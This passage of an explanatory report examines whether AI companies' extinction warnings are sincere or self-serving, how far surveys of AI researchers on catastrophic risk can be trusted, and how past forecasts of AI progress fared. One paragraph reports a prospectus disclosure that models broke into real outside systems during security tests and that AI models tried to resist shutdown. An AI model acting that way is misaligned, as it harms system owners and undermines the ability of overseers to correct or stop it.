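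There is less evidence about customers. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, when its staff were issuing some of their loudest warnings, but Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown mostly to the quality of its models compared with OpenAI's. Buyers seem to have chosen based on how well the product worked.

### Do the warnings come when money is needed?

Amodei published his first essay on slowing down in September, about two months before the listing, as the marketing theory predicts. He published the second on 30 November, eleven days after the listing, when the $81 billion had already been raised. If the aim was to sell those shares, he didn't need to publish the second essay. He still had reason to support the share price, though, and OpenAI had yet to list.

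Earlier warnings fit the theory less well. Serazio himself observes that the pause letter of March 2023, written before investors had put in hundreds of billions of dollars, made much the same claims as the warnings of 2026. But frontier AI companies are nearly always raising money, so almost any warning will fall close to a funding round. The extinction statement of May 2023 came a week after Anthropic announced a $450 million round, and the company had raised a total of $141 billion by October 2026. A better test would be to count each company's warnings month by month and check whether they cluster before funding rounds more than expected by chance.

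### Distraction and rules for rivals

The distraction theory predicts that people who read about extinction will care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments mostly found no such drop in concern. Jones suspects that extinction warnings may even have the opposite effect, because people who hear yet another prediction of doom start to wonder what it is covering up, whether copyright theft, bias or environmental damage. The warnings could still take up the time of legislators, who can pass only so many bills, and an experiment with headlines wouldn't detect that.

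Jones makes all three accusations but also calls the existential threat "very real", citing the risk of rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking infrastructure. A person can evidently think the companies are raising false alarms and still believe that AI is dangerous.

Regulatory capture is harder to judge, because a sincere company and a scheming one might ask for the same laws. In his November essay Amodei called for risk assessments, mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and evaluators with "employee-like access" to the companies. He also wanted the government to block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had kept up. Anthropic would be among the first to reach such thresholds, while a start-up with a small model might never reach them. But a newcomer that did catch up would have to pay for all the required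 assessments and tests, which Anthropic can easily afford.

Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whether or not other companies did, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. A company would say this if it led the market and wanted to stay ahead, or if it was frightened but thought slowing down alone was pointless.

Critics also disagree about what is wrong with the proposals. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) found the remedies in Amodei's September essay "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back. Matthew Petti, in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), complained that fear of superintelligence was making the industry less transparent and more concentrated. Either of them may be right about a particular proposal. But if critics treat weak rules as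 proof of a smokescreen and strict rules as proof of a power grab, no proposal could count in a company's favour. Critics would be fairer if they named in advance a rule that only a sincere company would accept, presumably one that would make the company give up its lead.

The training delay in November comes closer to this than any evidence Legum had. Amodei said it was not a response to any particular incident. But six weeks is short, and Anthropic had a reputation to repair. Two days earlier, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) had described a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

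### Sincere, profitable and true

The dispute conflates whether the speakers believe their warnings, whether their companies benefit from them, and whether the warnings are true. There is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, but it is uncertain whether Anthropic benefits overall. Answering those two questions doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous or how fast it is improving.

Neither sincerity nor a financial interest settles whether someone is right. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they sincerely expected Christ to return on 22 October, and they were wrong. The investor James Chanos began betting against the energy company Enron in late 2000, so he stood to make a lot of money if others came to share his doubts about its accounts. His doubts were justified, and Enron went bankrupt about a year later.

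In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green (2026) argues that hype is a problem because it concentrates power and resources in the AI industry, whether or not it describes AI accurately. Even if he is right, the warnings could still be true.

Other critics do dispute the claims themselves. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) quote a book by two of them that describes doomers and boosters as "two sides of the same coin" because both believe that AI will inevitably become autonomous and powerful. Vinsel's original complaint was the same, and it is valid only if the belief is false. People can measure whether AI is powerful, regardless of who profits from the answer.

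Seymour, in Jacobin, argues that a language model no more has goals of its own than a thermostat does. What researchers call its goals are, he says, just regularities in its output, so they can't give rise to further goals such as self-preservation. This objection would matter even if nobody at Anthropic had a financial stake in the company. Anthropic's prospectus contains evidence on both sides. The company disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, but said it found no sign that they were pursuing anything beyond their assigned tasks. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had tried to resist being shut down. A break-in may be just as serious for the system's owner even if the model has no goals in Seymour's sense.

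### Who profits from calm?

People who play down the danger have interests too. LeCun has bet on a rival kind of AI through a company that Alexander values at $3 billion. When LeCun (2023) called Vinsel's essay "excellent" in a post about the "imagined dangers" of new technology, he was working for Meta, which was building AI and did not want it restricted.

But the tests that suggest Amodei is sincere also suggest that LeCun is. He was already criticising language models while Meta was spending heavily on them, so he didn't adopt the view to suit his new company, and it can't always have been convenient for his employer. At least one of the two men is badly wrong, though LeCun is probably as sincere as Amodei.

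Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the US defence department dismissed September's extinction warning. The department was also fighting Anthropic in court, after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Critics outside government and industry have less at stake, but they still have some interests of their own. Bender and colleagues put their own book first on their reading list for anxious people, and Soares and Yudkowsky are selling a book that warns about AI.

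Anthropic described the danger more mildly in its prospectus than its chief executive did in his essays. Much more money probably depends on people staying calm about AI than on their being alarmed. As 24/7 Wall St. pointed out, investors have priced shares in chip makers, cloud companies and data-centre builders on the assumption that new models will keep arriving on schedule. Those businesses would lose a lot if governments took the warnings seriously enough to slow AI down.

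## What do surveys of AI researchers show, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

LeCun and Amodei both chose to speak in public, and both gain something if people believe them. Surveys also reach researchers, worried or not, who have never signed a letter or talked to a reporter. Most of them work at universities. If these researchers were not worried, the warnings would look like the views of a vocal few.

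### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known series comes from Grace's project AI Impacts, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first two surveys went to people who had recently published at either of two leading conferences, and drew 352 and 738 responses. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), added three more conferences and a journal. The team wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 researchers, and about 15% (2,778) replied.

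AI Impacts' 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, and in October 2025 Grace was still saying its results would come "soon". The paper's full title is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The project's website calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, but the team's own 2023 survey was much larger.

Each person saw only some of the questions. When a question had several versions, the team randomly assigned who saw which. The groups should therefore be similar apart from the wording they saw, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording.

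Some questions are about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others ask about AI in general. The table gives the median answers, and half of the respondents gave the median or a higher figure.

| Probability that respondents estimated | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
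| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes such an outcome | Not asked | 10% | 10% |
| AI advances cause such an outcome within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% |

The third row is odd because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind, which includes it. Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but the same gap appeared in both years. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to picture, and so makes it seem more likely. People also prefer round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

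Few respondents were confident either way. In 2023, 68% thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

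In the 2023 survey, 60% of respondents also said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there, while 17% said it had been faster in the first half. They may remember recent advances better. Still, they were answering a routine question about their own careers and were not trying to alarm anyone.

Respondents also assessed the argument that, once AI does nearly all research, recursive self-improvement could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about even odds of being broadly right.

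### The people who didn't answer

If only 15% of researchers answer a survey, the result will be wrong if the other 85% think differently, a problem called non-response bias. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) describes two prominent researchers among the 85%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that the people who do reply are more junior or keen to be heard.

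Only Dietterich's reason for refusing raises the problem the critics describe. Being too busy to respond may have nothing to do with a person's views on AI, but if many sceptics refused for the same reason as Dietterich, the published medians are too high.

Grace replied to the critics in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people would not have known that the survey asked about extinction. The team paid respondents $50 and sent several reminders, so that enthusiasm would not be the only reason to answer. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% finished the survey, which suggests that the extinction questions did not drive many people away.

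People could also leave before answering anything, as Dietterich did. AI Impacts says about 15% of those who look at the questions do this. If all of them had put the danger at zero, the median for everyone who opened the survey would have been at about the 41st percentile of the answers the team received. Grace says the 45th percentile is still 5%, so even this extreme assumption probably wouldn't lower the result very much. This calculation doesn't account for the much larger number of people who never opened the survey.

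Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Asked how much thought they had given the subject, some chose "very little", which the survey illustrated with "I can't remember thinking about this", and others chose "a little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times. These people are unlikely to have answered in order to warn the world about AI, yet their median was also 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest, so committed safety researchers can't have produced the result by themselves.

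This is a good answer to the objection that worried people were more likely to answer the survey, but it strengthens another. If someone who can't remember thinking about a question gives the same answer as everybody else, the answer may depend more on the question than on anything researchers know. Five per cent might just be the number an educated person writes down for something unlikely but not absurd. Grace points out that people who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. They could have better reasons for the same number, but the survey didn't ask most people for reasons.

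Other biases are smaller, and some point the other way. Women were about a third less likely to take part, according to AI Impacts, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher risk estimates, so including more of them would raise the overall estimate. People who publish at AI conferences have also chosen to work on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Their optimism could make them expect faster progress without making them more afraid of it.

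### Funding, assumptions and guesswork

AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has put a lot of effort into AI risk. Critics told Scientific American that this funding may have influenced how the team framed its questions. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct. She later added that funding for such work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money also went on paying respondents, which would make little sense if the aim was a biased sample.

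She is probably right that the funders didn't distort the answers. But they may well have influenced which questions were asked, since an organisation worried about present-day discrimination would hardly have written four versions of a question about extinction. The choice of questions affects what journalists report, though it doesn't make a respondent's answer of 5% any less sincere.

Dietterich also objected that respondents had to assume in some questions that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher expects. This is a fair objection to the first row of the table, because someone could give 5% on that assumption and a much smaller figure without it. But the question in the second row doesn't include the assumption and its median is the same, so the assumption can't explain the whole result.

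Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained to Scientific American of "baseless speculation about human extinction" with no mechanism specified. One version of the question did briefly name a mechanism, and its median estimate was twice as high. A detailed description, which van Erven seems to have wanted, might have raised the estimates further without making them any better founded.

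The strongest complaint about the surveys is that the answers are speculative. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis, and Grace doesn't say they had. She wrote that the forecasts are rough estimates and that respondents disagree so widely that the average individual forecast must be fairly inaccurate. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) makes the same objection to Hubinger's ">10%" figure, which she thinks sounds scientific but isn't backed by data.

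Grace defends the survey on the more modest ground that it shows some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People used to say that none did, which could reasonably have reassured the public if it were true. A government can't learn how large the danger is from a guess of 5%. But like an engineer who gives a bridge a 5% chance of collapsing, a researcher who makes that guess is at least telling people that he isn't sure AI is safe.

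The questions also combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and Grace suspects that many respondents had something other than literal extinction in mind, because several mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. News reports that call the figure a risk of extinction therefore overstate what the respondents said.

### What a change of wording can do

Wording can change the answers enormously. AI Impacts describes a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. They gave a group of respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for the probability of extinction as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. The answers were nearly a million times lower. A change of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

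No plausible argument about AI could justify both numbers. But the experiment changed the answer format and added the lightning comparison at the same time, so the comparison may have mattered as much as the format. Someone who has just read that lightning is a 1-in-300,000 danger may feel silly writing "1 in 20" for the end of the world. A percentage scale may also encourage whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%.

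Grace doubts that the effect undermines her surveys. She argues that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance could have entered 0% or 1% and wouldn't have chosen 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it's hard to believe that all of them meant a tiny number. She adds that nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, and that the effect might not appear among people with a highly quantitative education, which AI researchers have. An obvious test would be to give half of the respondents in the next AI Impacts survey the "1 in X" version.

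Smaller changes in wording also matter. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions a survey in which Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question about extremely bad outcomes and got a median answer of 2%.

Forecasts of when AI will match people at everything depend even more on how the question is worded. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

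The team also found that forecasts depended on whether respondents were asked for a number of years or a probability. Some got a fixed probability, such as 50%, and gave the number of years until AI could do every task. Others got a fixed number of years and gave the probability. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The groups were random halves of the same population, so the difference comes from the question format.

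The same survey produced two dates, 2047 and 2116, and a writer can quote the earlier one to make researchers sound alarmed or the later one to make them sound relaxed.

Comparisons between years are more trustworthy, because the team keeps nearly all its questions the same. A question that pushes answers upward presumably does so by a similar amount every time.

### Only 3% named extinction

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They ran a survey between 20 June and 22 July 2024 that included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 replies by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, behind hype with 5.1%.

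The survey doesn't suggest that AI researchers are unconcerned about the existential threat of AI, although an article about the results by Karanam, a member of the team, is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may well name misinformation first, because it is happening now. The question can't distinguish that person from someone who thinks extinction is impossible.

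The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team divided its categories. It separately counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and loss of human agency (1.0%). All four add up to at most 10%, about the same as malicious use. Some answers may fall into more than one category, and some people who worry about control aren't thinking of catastrophe, so the share who fear extinction most is below 10%, though probably above 3.4%. Karanam writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", for much the same reason.

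Non-response is a more serious problem for this survey than for Grace's. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers, without offering payment. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 replies. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. Grace compared her own rate of 15%, which counts everyone who answered any question, with a rate of 4% for theirs, which counts only the replies they analysed. A fairer comparison counts the people who finished each survey, about 14% for hers and 5% for theirs, which is a smaller gap than the one she gave.

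O'Donovan and colleagues drew their sample from a wider group, including researchers who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study AI. These people may know less about the newest models than NeurIPS authors do, or may be less caught up in the field's excitement. They also described the 3% as a "corrective" to what they see as AI safety's focus on speculative risks. If readers discount Grace's results because of her interest in extinction, they should discount these a little too.

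The two surveys' findings are more similar than their headlines suggest. In O'Donovan's survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. Most of Grace's respondents also expected good outcomes. The typical AI researcher in 2023 and 2024 seems to have been fairly optimistic about AI, worried mainly about how people would use it, and unwilling to rule out catastrophe when asked.

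### A room full of safety leaders

In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit of leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk let the organisers publish their answers to a survey. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The 2023 respondents had a median of 5% on a question that set no deadline.

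The high figure is unsurprising, because people come to a summit on preventing catastrophe largely because they already think one is likely. It still has some value as evidence, since some of them have spent years on the arguments and may be right. But it describes the people at that summit, and anyone who reports it as what AI experts think will exaggerate AI researchers' alarm several times over. Field's survey found a similar divide between safety researchers and everyone else.

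The Harvard audience that heard Soares speak was even more alarmed. According to Kestin and Soares, its average estimate before the talk was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the 1,321 AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023. Slightly different wording and two years of rapid progress may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from who chose to attend.

The same caution applies to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That could reflect a striking change of mood since 2024 or a sample more like the summit's, and we can't tell which from the fraction alone.

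### How the results get garbled

The same 1,321 researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Both figures are correct. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5%, but the 60% answer raises the mean to 15.6%. It is therefore wrong to call 16% the typical researcher's view, but it is just as misleading to quote only the median and leave out the many people who gave much higher figures.

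BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* made a different mistake when it reported that "according to" more than 1,500 researchers there is a 5 percent chance that superhuman AI will cause human extinction. The researchers disagreed enormously, and 5% was the median of their answers, not a figure they had agreed on. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* similarly attributed a chance of "at least" 10% to the respondents in general, when between 38% and 51% of them gave an answer that high.

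"Half of AI researchers" often means half of the people who replied to a survey. Half of 2,778 respondents is about 1,400 people, or about 7% of those the team wrote to. Nobody knows what those who didn't reply think, although Grace's checks make it reasonable to guess that many would have given similar answers.

Old survey results also stay in use after newer ones appear. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 AI models the extinction question and compared their answers with the 2023 figures, although the 2024 results were out. The paper warns that the models' answers are not independent judgements, because they probably echo published expert polls. Similar numbers from researchers and chatbots therefore should not count as two sources.

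Even professional forecasters can misreport their own results. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published findings from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI most closely matched a scenario of "rapid" progress. The average answer was 23%, which the report presented as the probability of rapid progress. A critic commenting under *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the institute had not asked for probabilities.

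Suppose every panelist is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". The average answer is 23%, and everyone is sure that most of the panel will choose something else. Now suppose 23% of the panelists are certain that everyone will choose "rapid", and the rest are certain that no one will. The average is again 23%, but the panelists strongly disagree about what will happen. The published number fits both cases, so it can't be a probability of rapid progress. The institute changed the wording after the criticism, and its report now describes the 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid".

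The word "catastrophic" can also mislead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. Financial losses of more than $100 billion, such as those from Hurricane Katrina, were enough to count as catastrophic. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. With that threshold, the result is less alarming than it sounds beside Grace's 5%. With practical precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell to five, including cyberattacks and unemployment.

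### Does faster progress mean more danger?

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked experts about major risks from AI, including a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the experts' forecasts imply the risk of a deadly AI catastrophe is about five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. In the rapid case, the experts attribute roughly two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI.

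Optimists and pessimists gave the same reason, that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting. These forecasts assume rapid progress, so they don't show that it will happen, and a small risk may still be small after a fivefold increase.

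But Grace and colleagues found that the median estimates of the chance of extinction or something similar did not change between 2022 and 2023, although respondents came to expect faster progress. If speed matters that much, their worry should have increased. The date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, after moving only one year in the previous six.

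Respondents' preference for round numbers could be hiding a modest increase, since a median can stay at 5% while many people's estimates rise. Or perhaps respondents expected safety research to speed up along with everything else. Many of them may also have thought carefully about when AI would arrive but given a stock answer about whether it would kill everyone.

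## How good have researchers' past judgements of AI progress been?

Researchers have been making dated predictions about AI for almost seventy years, and enough of those dates have passed to check who was too hopeful and who was too cautious. Between two successive surveys, Grace's respondents moved their date for machines beating people at every task by 13 years, so at least one of those dates must be wrong by several years.

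### Promises that came due

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. He had some reason for confidence, since he and Allen Newell had just built a program that proved theorems in logic. But IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, and a program didn't settle the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra whose importance mathematicians might dispute, until 1996. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". Two years later Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected researchers to have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

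In the 1965 article that introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, the British mathematician I. J. Good made a prediction that was closer to a warning than a promise. He thought it more probable than not that people would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. It would be the last invention they ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good got the date wrong, but he described much the same mechanism as Hinton and his co-authors did in 2026, which suggests that a person can understand a mechanism clearly without knowing when it will start.

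In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied a database of past predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year the forecaster was writing in. They also reported that experts' dates looked just like non-experts'. Grace later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her, but the cluster at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on the error.

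If researchers always say "about twenty years", the time between the forecast and the predicted date should never shrink. In Grace's surveys it shrank from 45 years in 2016 to about 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The latest figure is close enough to twenty to be suspicious, but the date it gives, 2047, matches an earlier forecast. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of around 2040 to 2050 from experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013. We'd expect the date in a sound forecast to stay about the same as the years pass, although two different groups could also agree by luck.

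### Too slow on mathematics

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, launched a contest in which professional forecasters predicted how well AI would do on four benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. His research group had helped create one of them, MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems. Another, MMLU, is a collection of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The next year, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. Some were experts on these threats, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with very good records of predicting events.

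The results below come from Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best score on MMLU by June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% |
| AI performs at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Experts: 8.6% chance. Superforecasters: 2.3% chance | It did so in July 2025 |

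The MATH forecast was closer to looking good than it appears in the table. The 50.3% result came out on the day the contest closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the result had come out a day later, the forecasters would have seemed slightly too optimistic instead of far too cautious. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, about $2,500 to predict the best score in 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that it would be higher than 50.3%, a score AI reached four years before then.

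An outcome given an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve, so the olympiad result alone doesn't prove that the experts were bad forecasters. They were also surprised on three other AI questions in the tournament, about MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. But they weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models led to all four, so it's fairer to count them as one or two large surprises. The forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general, since they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

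AI researchers probably did worse than the forecasters at first. Steinhardt thought the 2021 forecasts were too aggressive, even though he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. For 2023 he registered his own predictions, and both results fell well within the ranges he gave. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) he judged that the tournament's AI experts had also done better than its superforecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) wrongly says that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did in the 2023 round, which had been Steinhardt's impression a year before that round.

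He suspected that researchers had improved partly because they were now writing down numbers, with a little money at stake, whereas his earlier impression came from hallway chats. Most warnings are more like those chats, since a researcher can tell a reporter that progress is frightening without having to predict what score a model will get by a given date.

### Twenty-seven years, or three

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on Grace's 2016 survey, acknowledged that experts might have no special ability to foresee AI progress and that many of its shorter-term forecasts would soon be testable. Grace and colleagues found that respondents to the 2023 survey gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey and earlier dates for the other three. Forecasts for full automation of every occupation moved from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116.

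Even the big shift between 2022 and 2023 is puzzling. The predicted dates for 32 individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, while the predicted date for AI doing all tasks moved 13 years earlier. Distant dates have more room to move, but ChatGPT also came out in between, and some of the shift may reflect a change in researchers' mood.

The respondents in 2023 were still much too cautious about mathematics. They gave AI even odds of proving theorems publishable in top journals within 22 years, and of solving a famous open problem within 27, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes much faster progress. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved a fairly well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, about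 three years after the forecast, the company solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the flow of fluids. In October it released 706 significant results at once, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

The respondents also seem to have got the order wrong. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years before it solved a Millennium problem, but as far as is publicly known, the mathematics came first. Forecasts for other tasks are harder to score. Grace and colleagues put AI 19 years away from researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper, and scoring that forecast requires a judgement about what counts as high quality.

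Many other people were surprised too. In 2025, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Even after the Navier-Stokes result, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, but that question sets a harder test because it requires AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Alpöge says that he guided the search for the Riemann proof and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late on (MoveTheNeedle.news,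 *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

One of the better predictions came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. In June of that year the president of the Clay Institute said AI was "very far away" from having anything serious to say about any of the problems. Hassabis's estimate was off by about two months, and a different company solved the problem.

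Sceptics' predictions have also fared badly. In a January 2022 podcast, LeCun said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Fourteen months later, GPT-4 could answer such questions. LeCun could reply that describing a table isn't the same as understanding one, but that is a different claim and much harder to test. The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt bet in 2025 against AI being able to write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, and had conceded by August 2026, as Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* describes.

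### Too fast on other things

Forecasters have also overestimated progress recently, mostly when predicting what AI would do outside a mathematics test. The website AI Forecast Ledger grades high-profile public predictions. Its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted five that had come due by early September 2026, of which only the olympiad medal was a hit. The four misses were Hinton's 2016 remark that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten; Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code; Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025; and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

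Five predictions chosen because they drew attention are a poor sample, and scoring them as right or wrong treats a prediction that comes true a few months late the same as one that comes true decades late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. Todd thought a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen. Hinton's prediction about radiologists doesn't fit that rule at all, but Amodei's prediction about code fits it fairly well. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI produced most of the code at the major AI companies.

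Todd found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and that superforecasters had expected even slower progress. This conclusion supports his long-held view that AI might arrive soon, but he also judged his own 2025 forecasts too slow.

The people who worry most about AI have a mixed record of predicting its progress. Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI equity by refusing to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and humans lose control. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, would reach 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, the group that produced the scenario.

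Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a larger group of 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly. Their forecasts erred in both directions, although they should have been too high if alarm made people exaggerate AI's progress. The median forecast was almost right on a very hard mathematics benchmark (40%, against an actual 40.7%), too high on SWE-bench Verified (88%, against 80.9%) and 20 points too low on a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Their clearest overestimate was of how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem (2%, against about 0.6%).

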